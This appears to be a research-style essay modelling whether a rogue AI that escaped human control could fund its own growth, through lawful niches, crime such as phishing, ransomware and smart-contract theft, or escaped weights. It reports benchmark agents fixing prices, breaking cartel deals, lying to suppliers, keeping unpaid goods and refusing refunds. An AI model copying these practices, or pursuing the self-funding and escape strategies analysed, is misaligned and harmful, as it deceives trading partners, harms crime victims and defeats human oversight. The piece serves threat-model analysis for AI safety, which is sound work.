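Competition cut profits by about a quarter. The erosion argument predicts a fall, but most of the profit remained. The results of July's games were similar. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, compared with $9,619 and $11,182 when each played alone. Kimi K3, the open-weight model, finished with about $3,200, so the agents also differed in how well they sold.

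Two features of the Arena help keep profits up. The number of sellers is fixed, so high earnings can't attract a fourth machine. The three machines in September's games also gained, in total, more than twice what a single machine typically gained alone, which suggests that they weren't just dividing one machine's customers among themselves. The Arena therefore tests competition among a few sellers rather than free entry.

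### Price-fixing and penny wars

The agents can email each other, and several models have used this to fix prices. In July's games, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that the agents wrote to each other under pseudonyms.

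At $2.14, the drinks still sold for 43% more than their wholesale price. Removing that markup would take another 64 one-cent cuts, so rivals can undercut each other for quite a while and stay profitable.

How often agents collude depends heavily on the model. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in an earlier version of the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in its Arena games. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted offers to fix prices, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It described "penny wars" that were squeezing both it and a competitor. It still finished behind both rivals in the Arena.

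Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, and none of the three models in September's games colluded. Their profits fell by only about a quarter, so cartels can't be the main reason that profits persist in the Arena. The fixed number of sellers is a better explanation.

The agents' balances also include some money that a careful company would not have kept. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and all three models lied to suppliers about prices.

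### Scores on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests almost nothing except an agent's ability to do the work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture and software. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and its result counts only if it would meet the standard a client expects of a professional.

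When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model. Grok models improved even faster on Vending-Bench 2, from an average balance of $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. Explanations of low earnings that rely on what agents can't do may therefore be out of date within months.

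The average project on the index is worth about $580. If clients pay that price only for acceptable work, an agent with a 2.5% success rate earns about $15 per attempt, and one with a 41.3% success rate earns about $240. This assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. If each attempt costs $20 in compute, the first agent loses money, while the second takes in about $12 for every dollar it spends.

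A rogue AI could grow extremely fast at that rate, but only while clients still pay human prices. Let *s* be an agent's success rate and *a* the cost of an attempt. The agent has to make *a*/*s* on each accepted project to break even, which is $800 at a success rate of 2.5% and about $48 at 41.3%. When lawful companies use equally good agents, competition pushes the price of a project down to their own *a*/*s*. A rogue AI then takes in

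*p*/*c* = (*s* of the rogue AI / *s* of its rivals) × (*a* of its rivals / *a* of the rogue AI)

If a rogue AI and its competitors have the same success rate and costs, the result is 1, whether they succeed on 2.5% of projects or 90%. Better models make AI work cheaper for clients, but they give a rogue AI a margin only if it gets them before its competitors do.

In November 2026, a rogue AI was more likely to be behind its lawful competitors. Anyone could pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% on the index. If lawful companies used Fable 5.2 and prices fell to their costs, a rogue AI with a 21% success rate would recover only about half of its spending. With its own copy of Fable 5.2, it would gain only the markup that Anthropic charges customers.

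The index also omits much of what defeated the agents in the other trials. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can replace a whole profession. Agents in the index start with a project and clear instructions, so they don't have to find the client, win their trust or collect the money. A lawful company can have its staff do those things and use a better model as soon as it comes out, whereas a rogue AI with the same model would still have to get past the bot checks.

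## Niche markets in lawful work

Competition brings a price down to cost only if buyers can easily replace one supplier with another, so a capable rogue AI could look for work where suppliers are hard to replace.

This reply is strongest for a small AI. At $2.74 an hour, one H100 costs about $2,000 a month. Suppose an AI that fits on one H100 finds a few clients who together pay $4,000 a month for something nobody else offers. It would take in $2 per dollar of cost, enough to double every month, and companies with billions in quarterly revenue would hardly notice. It could also try hundreds of small, unusual markets and keep only the profitable ones.

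A niche stays profitable only if something keeps other suppliers out, so the rogue AI needs a barrier that it can get past but lawful suppliers can't or won't.

### Uneven pressure on freelancers

Freelance platforms provide the best evidence so far that AI lowers some prices much more than others. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) analyzed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They estimated how well freelancers' self-descriptions, credentials, reputations and hourly rates predicted how many contracts they got. They then compared work that AI can speed up a lot, such as translation, with work it barely affects, such as audio production.

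After the release of ChatGPT, contracts in the most exposed work fell by 7% relative to unexposed work. Self-descriptions, credentials and reputation together became 7.8% less important, while price became 1.1% more important. The changes were larger in the last year of the data, when clients were also shifting towards cheaper freelancers. Buyers of exposed work are therefore starting to behave as the erosion argument assumes, though the shift towards price is still small. The study can't show whether rates fell, because it applies the rates freelancers posted in March 2026 to the whole period.

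Some freelancers do describe falling rates. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. One said designers in his community used to refuse to make a logo for less than $5, but people now charge $1 to $3. Another said clients offer less because they could do the job with AI. Only three of the 30 described price pressure directly, and the one who described logo prices blamed inexperienced newcomers before he blamed AI. In contrast, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators' earnings fell without much change in their prices, presumably because they got less work.

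Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted over three million job postings into 116 groups of skills. By September 2023, postings for work that AI could replace had fallen 24% relative to postings for unaffected work. More recent figures come from *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* in The Financial Express and from Upwork (2026), which has a commercial interest in skilled freelancing.

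| Measure | More exposed or simpler work | Less exposed or more complex work |
|---|---|---|
| Postings after ChatGPT, to September 2023 (Teutloff and colleagues) | "About us" pages −59%, Western European translation −23% | fiction and editing: no significant fall |
| Upwork postings in 2025 (The Financial Express) | writing −32%, translation −20% | web and mobile development −13% |
| Earnings over the past year (Upwork) | creative production with generative AI: −13% per contract | complex work with AI: +45% |

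*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cautions that the wider economy may explain part of the decline. But the pattern extends beyond freelancing. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) found that wages in highly exposed work fell 4.9% relative to work with little exposure.

All these studies measure demand or pay for human work, which is an unreliable guide to what an AI could earn. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for translation held up better in Arabic and Hebrew than in Western European languages, and they point out that language models were worse at the less common languages. A rogue AI would have been worse at them too, so work that held up because AI did it badly would not have been a niche for it.

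In exposed work, a rogue AI also competes with its clients' own AI subscriptions. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) tracked companies' spending through the payments company Ramp. For each dollar they cut from freelance platforms, the companies that had relied most on those platforms spent only 3 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic. A less reliant group spent 30 cents more. More than half of the companies that used freelance platforms in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

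If the AI does the same work, hiring a rogue AI at half the human price would still cost more than doing the job in-house. But the true saving is smaller, because Stevens couldn't count all the costs of using AI, such as extra engineers, and companies may have left some of the work undone.

### Work that needs private knowledge

According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, freelance tasks were among the first that AI replaced, partly because they require little institutional knowledge. Work that depends on a client's files, history and habits is harder to hand to a chatbot. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, gives the example of a software developer who can use AI to write code but still has to understand the client's business problem. One of Hasan's interviewees said that clients often build 60–70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and then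 need a fairly senior developer.

This market is large and growing. Upwork reports that the volume of professional services in which experts use AI grew 72% in a year, while earnings rose 22%.

In niche markets where the work requires a client's private information, the client decides who gets access. A lawful supplier can sign a confidentiality agreement and be sued for breaking it. An anonymous seller can't credibly make that commitment, so the restriction that keeps competitors out will usually keep a rogue AI out too.

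A rogue AI with a convincing false identity might still get hired, and it would be hard to replace once it knew the client's business. But that knowledge would help little with the next client, who would also have to decide to trust the AI. The AI could instead build a private dataset from public sources, though a lawful competitor could build the same one.

### Work that rests on reputation or a license

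Technical ability may not be enough for an AI to replace human workers. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, notes that AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, yet demand and pay for radiologists are at record levels. Radiology still needs people because real cases vary and mistakes carry liability. A rogue AI could enter such a market only by hiring a licensed person or impersonating one, and a person it hired could demand most of the income.

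Reputation is a weaker barrier, since a seller with a made-up name can collect ratings by doing good work at low prices. Siddiq and Zhang's results suggest that a newcomer now has a better chance in exposed work, because clients there care less about reputation. But they care less because they increasingly see the work as a commodity, so the barrier is falling mainly in markets where margins are shrinking.

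Established freelancers have already lost some of that protection. Xiang Hui and co-authors, writing for Brookings, found that freelancers in exposed occupations got 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less after new AI tools appeared in 2022. The best performers lost the most, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*.

If a rogue AI did earn a good reputation, it could run hundreds of copies behind one trusted account and so use that reputation on a larger scale than a person could. But the platform could cut off all the copies' income by closing that account.

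### Lawful work that mainstream AIs refuse

Erotic writing and sexual role-play between adults are legal in many countries, but ChatGPT won't provide them. OpenAI announced an "adult mode" in October 2025 but shelved it five months later after staff, advisors and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

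This niche suits a rogue AI better than the previous two. The barrier is a company's policy, which anyone running an open-weight model without safety restrictions can ignore. Buyers want an AI, so the seller doesn't have to pass as human. They also don't need a contract, and they may become attached to a particular character, which makes them less likely to leave over a small price difference.

Very small operators also make money in this niche. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Noé Campo, who built a companion chatbot site called Seewa AI alone in three weeks. It had nearly 400 users and about $100 in monthly revenue, from subscriptions at $12.49 or $24.99 a month. Another developer, Minh Luong, attracted the first 10,000 users to OpenCharacter, a similar site, by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers.

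Campo's income is about 25 cents per user per month. At that rate, an AI would need roughly 8,000 users to cover the rent on one H100. With 10,000, it would take in about $1.25 per dollar of GPU rent, if one GPU could serve them all. That could plausibly support a small rogue AI if it can find the users, but the agent that tried to promote GutCheck couldn't post on Reddit.

Estimates of the total AI companion market differ enormously. All Global News's *AI Companion Apps Market* (2025) cites the research firm Appfigures, which counted $82 million in worldwide revenue from companion apps in the first half of 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, cited by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, put the UK sector alone at about £1.3 billion in 2024. These can't be measures of the same thing, and the larger figure probably includes many services that aren't mobile apps.

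The market for companion apps is easy to enter. Of the 337 companion apps with revenue that Appfigures found, 128 had launched that year. Campo and Luong each started alone, and Luong's site let users bring open models that would write almost anything. A rogue AI would compete with dozens of lawful developers who have the same tools and would find it easier to open a bank account.

Large companies can enter these markets too. TechSpot notes that Grok, a mainstream chatbot, already has a "Spicy" mode with looser restrictions. If OpenAI changed its policy, hundreds of millions of people could get the same service from an app they already use.

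Payment is another obstacle. Fortune (2025) reported that Civitai, a site for AI-generated images, stopped users from making fake images of real people after pressure from credit card processors. A seller can avoid handling cards by working through a platform. Asplund (2026), in *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year*, estimates that Fanvue, which accepts entirely AI-generated adult performers, reached $100 million in annualized revenue in 2025, up from $40 million a year earlier. But its main rival in that niche, Fansly, banned photorealistic AI content in June 2025, and a seller that depends on Fanvue could lose its business if Fanvue did the same.

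Some of this work may become illegal. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found sites that attract young users and check ages with little more than a tickbox, and the UK government is considering age limits for chatbots.

### Products nobody sells yet

A rogue AI needs no license or reputation to invent a new product, and a new product has no competitors at first. New kinds of work appear quickly. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled after the release of ChatGPT, and Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that demand for AI video generation and editing grew 329% in a year.

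Fast growth in demand doesn't keep prices up, however. On Upwork, the number of new contracts for creative production with generative AI rose 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell 13%. Total earnings therefore rose about 65%, but a freelancer with the same number of contracts earned less.

A new product usually has no protection except that nobody else has thought of it, and an AI that advertises its product also shows it to competitors. Good new products are also hard to find. Andon Labs' 15-business trial was a rough test of selling new products, since it excluded anything a chatbot could supply, and every business lost money.

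### The race between compute and problems

Even if each niche fills up, a rogue AI could keep earning if new ones appeared fast enough. Garicano, in a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, models this as a race between the supply of compute and the "stock of problems", meaning jobs ready for an AI to attempt.

When there are more problems than compute can handle, compute is scarce and commands a high rent. When there is more compute than problems, some chips sit idle and their rent falls to zero. The income then goes to whoever owns the problems, for example by controlling access to customers. (This assumes the AI can work without a person. If every job needs one, the income goes to people instead.)

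The number of problems isn't fixed, because entrepreneurs can create more. Garicano describes the cost of doing so as a "packaging cost". It covers turning a messy need into a clear task, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. The last problem worth taking on has to break even:

price of the problem + rent of the compute = expected value of the AI's work

Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and the AI solves 80% of them, so its work is worth $80 on average. Competition among entrepreneurs pushes the price of a problem down to its packaging cost, and compute earns what is left:

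| Packaging cost | Price of a problem | Rent of the compute | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | $50 | people keep creating problems, and compute stays scarce |
| $70 | $70 | $10 | the same, but compute is cheap |
| $90 | $80 | $0 | nobody creates problems, and a glut of compute can follow |

New niches keep appearing as long as packaging costs less than the AI's work is worth. GPU rents rose for much of 2026, which suggests that compute was still scarce, although the unsold servers reported in the autumn may be an early sign that the scarcity is easing. Garicano assumes that every problem costs the same to package. If people package the easiest problems first, the cost will rise as those run out, and a glut will become more likely.

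A steady supply of niches doesn't give a rogue AI a margin. In the first row, it pays $30 to package a problem and $50 for compute, and receives $80. To profit, it has to package problems more cheaply than other suppliers, and most of the packaging cost looks higher for an anonymous seller. Clients will be slower to share data with it, check its work more carefully and worry more about paying it. If packaging costs the rogue AI $45 instead of $30, it spends $95 to earn $80 and loses 16% of its capacity each cycle. If it finds a need that it can package for $10, which is what a niche means in this model, it spends $60 and earns a 33% margin.

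A glut would let a rogue AI run for very little money, though chip owners would still charge for electricity. The AI would struggle to find paying work unless it already had customers, in which case it could keep most of what they paid.

### How far a niche can carry growth

The AI that earns $4,000 a month and has one H100 has about $2,000 left after paying rent. If its niche is full, any GPUs it adds have to do ordinary work, which may only break even. Income from the niche then pays for one more GPU each month, much as income from the hijacked GPUs did in the earlier example, and the AI has 13 after a year.

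To keep doubling every month, a rogue AI would need 4,096 GPUs after a year and about 4,100 niches like the first. Those niches would have to bring in a total of more than $16 million a month. All the companion apps that Appfigures tracked earned less than $14 million a month combined.

A larger niche could support more copies, but it would be easier for others to notice. Character.AI, a companion platform with millions of users, drew so much attention that small developers rushed to sign up the teenagers it turned away. Even without outside competitors, the AI's own copies would have to cut prices to find more customers.

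Small niches are much more useful for keeping a rogue AI running. An AI that takes in $2 in revenue for every dollar of cost could lose half its machines every month, before they had earned anything, and still afford to replace them.

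## Income from crime

The law keeps honest companies out of theft, fraud and extortion, however well these pay. A rogue AI willing to break the law could therefore earn money where legitimate AI labor doesn't compete.

One possible defense against rogue AIs is for a developer to privately use its own AI to take all the easy opportunities to make money online, leaving none for rogue AIs. But a commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* who discussed this defense expected that criminal opportunities "will not be depleted" by lawful automated businesses, and that computer security and protection against scams would therefore be extremely important.

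The reader who predicted that lone agents would die out didn't think crime would save them, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would gladly corner the criminal market, with the same advantages that large companies have in lawful markets. The reader added that governments might even run their own criminal AIs, with enough restrictions to limit the disruption.

A rogue AI would also face competition in crime, from AIs that people run for criminal purposes. How they compete depends on the crime. A buyer of stolen passwords can choose the cheapest seller, just as a buyer of translations can. Fraud victims don't compare prices, so fraudsters can't undercut each other, but they do compete for a limited number of people with money to lose.

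### What victims lose and what criminals take

The Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports mainly from Americans, received just over a million complaints in 2025. Victims reported losing $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud made up about 85% of the losses. Complaints involving AI accounted for $893 million.

Many victims never report a crime, so nobody knows the total loss precisely. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of the true American loss. That estimate is seven times the reported figure.

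Criminals also collect less than their victims lose. In ransomware attacks, they lock an organization's files and demand payment to release them. These attacks brought in about $820 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). A single cyberattack that year, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, did about $2.5 billion in economic damage, three times the total of those payments. Most of the damage came from halted production, which earned the attackers nothing.

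Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments, so its figures are closer to what criminals receive. Its head of cyber threat intelligence told the US Senate that cryptocurrency scams took in at least $14 billion worldwide in 2025, a total that will probably reach $17 billion as the firm identifies more of them (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). Thieves stole another $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*).

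These figures are revenues, and the profits are unknown. Criminals have to pay for software, staff, money laundering and often access to a victim's network. Access seems cheap, since Chainalysis counted only $14 million in payments to the brokers who sell it, less than 2% of ransomware revenue. Chainalysis gives no total for the other costs.

A rogue AI would need very little of this money to survive. One ten-thousandth of $14 billion is $1.4 million a year, enough to rent about 58 H100s at $2.74 an hour. Rivaling the large AI companies would take far more, since even all $17 billion would cover only about five months of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

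### Criminals with AI

Criminals already pay for AI. Burns Koven compared scams whose cryptocurrency payments showed purchases of AI tools with scams whose payments did not. The first group took in an average of $3.2 million per operation, against $719,000 for the second. This is good evidence that a rogue AI would face well-equipped competitors, though it doesn't prove that AI quadrupled the scams' income, because bigger operations may be more likely to buy AI tools.

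Some criminal operations are very large. North Korea accounted for about 59% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, or roughly $2 billion. Organized groups based in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion. The FBI notes that these groups use trafficked people as forced labor.

However, a small newcomer can buy some of the advantages of scale instead of building them. In the Chinese-language criminal markets that Burns Koven describes, vendors offer AI software, lists of potential victims and money laundering, and customers leave reviews. A rogue AI could presumably buy these services too.

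No single group has a monopoly on ransomware. Chainalysis reports that the big groups have broken up and that some analysts now count as many as 85 active groups. This matters because competition and monopoly in a criminal market would have opposite effects on a rogue AI's income.

### Phishing as a commons

Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or other details that give access to their money. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) argues that phishing pays badly because it needs little equipment or skill.

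"A Profitless Endeavor: Phishing as Tragedy of the Commons" compares phishing to fishing in open water. No one can limit access to potential victims, so anyone who sees a profit can join in. Money that one phisher steals is no longer there for others, and victims become more careful. Each phisher therefore earns less as more join, and people keep joining until the average phisher earns no more than they could elsewhere. Economists call this overuse of a shared resource a tragedy of the commons.

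An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the average takings from an hour of phishing are

*T* = 100 − *E*

where *T* is in dollars and *E* is the number of hours, in thousands, that all phishers together work in a month. An hour costs each phisher a fixed amount, which includes the wage they could have earned doing something else. New phishers join until *T* equals that cost:

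| Cost of an hour | Hours per month when entry stops | Total takings per month |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20,000 | $1.6 million |
| $50 | 50,000 | $2.5 million |
| $10 | 90,000 | $900,000 |
| $1 | 99,000 | $99,000 |

In every row, phishers take in $1 for each $1 of cost, so the average phisher has no margin. Below $50, making phishing cheaper also reduces the total amount stolen, because the extra effort uses up potential victims faster than new ones appear. Herley and Florêncio believed phishing had reached this stage. In *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley told Dark Reading that automation lowers the barrier to entry, and that the return falls with it.

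A rogue AI could still earn high margins from crime for a while. If takings are $50 an hour because humans won't work for less, and the AI needs only $10 an hour to cover its costs, it takes in $5 per dollar of cost. Once enough others have similar tools, takings fall to $10 an hour and the margin disappears. Herley and Florêncio describe the same sequence for any new method that cuts costs, and call the opportunity short-lived.

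It is uncertain how quickly newcomers would end the unusual profits from a new kind of crime. English privateers, who had government permission to plunder Spanish and French ships between 1625 and 1630, made unusual profits for up to four years. The danger, and reports that underestimated how much silver and gold Spain was shipping, discouraged newcomers. In the Klondike gold rush, more than 100,000 people set out within six months of the news, and the gold was mostly gone in two years. Criminals can download a new tool much faster than prospectors could reach the Yukon, so their unusual profits may end sooner.

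A rogue AI could earn more from phishing if a cartel cornered the market than if entry were open. Suppose an hour of phishing costs everyone $10. A cartel that controlled all phishing would maximize its profit by limiting the work to 45,000 hours, at which point each hour brings in $55. A rogue AI that entered without the cartel's permission would receive $5.50 per dollar of cost, compared with $1 under open entry. The prediction that cartels will take over the criminal market therefore implies lower earnings for a rogue AI only if the cartels can keep it out, or if they fail to corner the market and instead add to the competition.

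### Does the evidence fit?

Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishing cost Americans $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure. They assumed that phishers obtained passwords from 0.37% of 165 million internet users a year, that half of those cases led to theft, and that the typical loss was $200. Divided among the 113,000 people observed in an online criminal market in another study, the total is about $540 each. They warn that the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and some people in that market may not have been phishers.

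More recent figures also suggest that phishing pays little per victim. It was the most common complaint to the FBI in 2025, with about 192,000 cases, but the average reported loss was only about $1,100. The average for investment fraud was about $118,500. (Phishing may also be the first step in crimes that appear elsewhere in the FBI's figures.)

Total losses don't fit the simple version of the theory, though. Reported losses to all internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, even as software made many scams easier. More reporting and the spread of cryptocurrency probably explain part of the rise. The first two rows of the table suggest another reason. If a crime takes so much work that few people attempt it, making it easier increases the total amount stolen. Investment scammers often spend a long time winning a victim's trust, and AI can do that part of the work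 at low cost. A rogue AI would probably face less competition there than in phishing, where test agents that emailed strangers invoices for things they hadn't ordered would compete with many other scammers.

Ransomware looks more crowded. Attackers claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, while total payments fell by 8%. Chainalysis expects its payment total for 2025 to rise to about $900 million as it identifies more payments. Even then, payments per claimed victim would have dropped by a third. The founder of the site that counts the claims said attackers seemed to be "working harder for diminishing returns".

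Crowding is only one possible cause. Some groups repost old victims, which inflates the count, and police have disrupted services that attackers rely on. Victims also have better backups. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, found that organizations restored their files from backups in 66% of cases where attackers had encrypted them, up 12 percentage points. Attackers succeeded in encrypting data in 56% of attacks, compared with 50% a year earlier, so they hadn't become less capable.

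Competition has clearly lowered at least one criminal price, without any lawful company taking part. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Darkweb IQ, which supplied those figures to Chainalysis, attributes the fall to oversupply and says AI-assisted tools are one reason the trade became easier to enter. Access with extensive control over a large company's systems still sells at a premium. A rogue AI that sold ordinary access would have lost more than two-thirds of its revenue per sale over those three years, much as it might have in translation.

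### Getting paid to risk prison

Illegal work can pay well if few people are willing to do it. In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that drug prices are high largely because dealers want compensation for the risk of prison, injury or death. Deep-sea divers likewise earn more than people who do similar work on land.

Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, break down the cost of cocaine sold in the United States in 1990:

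| Component | Share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |
| Compensation for risk of prison | 24% |
| Retail labor | 13% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Seizures of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Higher-level labor | about 3% |
| Packaging, processing and inventory | about 2% |
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |

Most of the cost of importing cocaine also pays for risk. A courier company would fly a kilogram of legal cargo from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, whereas smugglers added about $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of cocaine.

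An AI has no body to injure or imprison. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, suspects that arrest wouldn't deter AI agents as easily as it deters people. Suppose that in some kind of cybercrime, 24% of the price pays human offenders for the risk of prison. A rogue AI that had all the other costs but didn't need that payment would spend 76 cents to earn $1. Its *p*/*c* would be 1.32, and it would double in about two and a half cycles. (The 24% comes from cocaine, and the share in cybercrime may be quite different.)

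The AI would collect this payment as long as human criminals who fear prison still did much of the work. Those criminals would set the price, as lawful companies that pay for supervision do in the earlier example. Thieves don't charge a price, but the effect is similar, because fear of prison deters some people from stealing and leaves more to steal for those who aren't afraid.

AI would also help human criminals reduce the risk they take per hour of work. Suppose a criminal wants an extra $100,000 a year for risking prison. Someone who works 2,000 hours alone has to earn an extra $50 an hour. Someone who runs 100 AI agents around the clock gets 876,000 hours of work for the same risk, so they need only an extra 11 cents an hour. A larger operation may attract more police attention, so the real saving is probably smaller, but the extra pay needed per hour would still fall a lot. Caulkins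 and Reuter similarly explain that street dealers receive most of the money in the drug trade because their risk is spread over far fewer grams than a smuggler's.

A rogue AI would also compete with people whom the threat of prison doesn't deter. North Korea is unlikely to jail hackers who steal for it, and the trafficked workers in scam compounds have no choice. Their bosses may already be keeping some of the extra income that compensates criminals for risk, or reducing it by competing with other criminals.

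Drug prices are another reason not to count on this payment. Caulkins and Reuter consider it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison rose more than fivefold between 1985 and 2005, yet the price of cocaine fell by three-quarters. They still think the theory holds on average in the long run, but other changes in a market can outweigh it for many years.

The police can't imprison a rogue AI, but they can take its money and shut down its servers. Security Point Break (2026) reports that in 2025 an FBI team froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to steal in the cases it handled. An AI that spent $1 to steal $2 and then lost 58% of the $2 would keep 84 cents, less than it spent. Most criminals lose a smaller share, since the frozen money equals only about 3% of all reported losses. But crime attracts investigators, and being discovered could also cost the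 AI its lawful income.

### Stealing from smart contracts

In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues compared what AI agents could steal from smart contracts with what the agents cost to run. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers cryptocurrency automatically. Because the contract holds the money, researchers can put a dollar value on any flaw that would let someone take it. The study tested the agents on copies of real contracts in a simulator, so no real money was at risk.

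The researchers first tested the models on contracts that criminals had already attacked, counting only attacks too recent to be in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took a combined $4.6 million in simulated money. This total is weak evidence of how profitable such attacks would be, because the researchers already knew that the contracts had exploitable flaws. Two contracts also accounted for 92% of the value.

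The more useful test covered 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two it could rob, for a total of $3,694. Running it on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or $109 per successful attack. The *p*/*c* was therefore 1.06. An AI that could repeat this result would take more than 11 cycles to double.

An AI with its own copy of GPT-5 could have earned a higher margin, since the $3,476 was what OpenAI charged. If that price included OpenAI's average gross margin for 2025, the compute cost about $2,000. If the AI ran the model as efficiently as OpenAI, it would have taken in about $1.83 for each dollar spent on compute.

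However, two flaws are too few for a reliable estimate. The more valuable one was worth about $2,500, and without it GPT-5 would have earned back only about a third of what it spent. The same flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws, and so did other competitors. A real attacker used one to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it. An independent hacker rescued the money at risk from the other and returned it to its owners. If two criminals had each run GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts, they would have spent a total of $6,952 to steal $3,694, or 53 cents for each dollar spent.

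The models in the study are now more than a year old. Xiao and colleagues found that simulated takings from past attacks had been doubling every 1.3 months, and that newer Claude models needed fewer tokens for each success. A current model would probably find more flaws for less money, but so would the models everyone else uses, and only one attacker can profit from each flaw.

### What lawful AI changes

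Sanctioned AI labor can reduce criminal income, for example by raising GPU rents, even though it never competes for that income. In the worked example, renting a GPU costs $14 an hour when suppliers sell 20 million units of lawful work and $25 when they sell 75 million. A crime that brings in $30 per GPU-hour has a margin of 114% at the lower rent and 20% at the higher one. An AI running on hijacked machines would avoid this loss because it pays no rent.

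Lower wages could also reduce a rogue AI's income from crime. In Herley and Florêncio's model, a crime ends up paying about as much as the people who commit it could earn elsewhere. If AI reduces what they can earn lawfully, more of them will turn to crime and accept lower returns, which would leave less for a rogue AI but be bad for victims in general.

Cheap AI also makes defense cheaper. Having GPT-5 check one smart contract cost $1.22 on average. A developer can pay that to check a contract before publishing it, whereas an attacker has to pay for thousands of checks to find a few flaws. If every developer did this, an attacker with the same model would still spend $3,476 but would find only the flaws those checks had missed. A 6% fall in revenue would have wiped out GPT-5's small profit.

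But these tools help only if developers use them. When Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the owners of the two vulnerable contracts, one didn't reply and the other had left no way to be contacted.

Checking software for flaws does little against fraud, because victims usually send the money themselves. Fraud causes most of the losses that victims report to the FBI. Burns Koven argues that AI can help warn banks and cryptocurrency companies of a likely scam before the payment goes through, but that they need clearer guidance on when they may stop customers from spending their own money. Until they act on such warnings, a rogue AI would probably find it easier to defraud people than to hack well-checked software.

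## Earning before competitors catch up

A rogue AI that could do valuable work no other AI could do yet would not need to find a niche or commit crimes to earn high margins. It could charge far more than its compute cost until competitors caught up, and by then it might already be large.

### What escaped weights could sell for

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, argue that an escaped AI could be rich from the start because its weights are valuable. In their example, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, and a copy of Alice escapes. Alpha has between 100 and a million times the copy's resources, so the copy may seem likely to take a very long time to matter.

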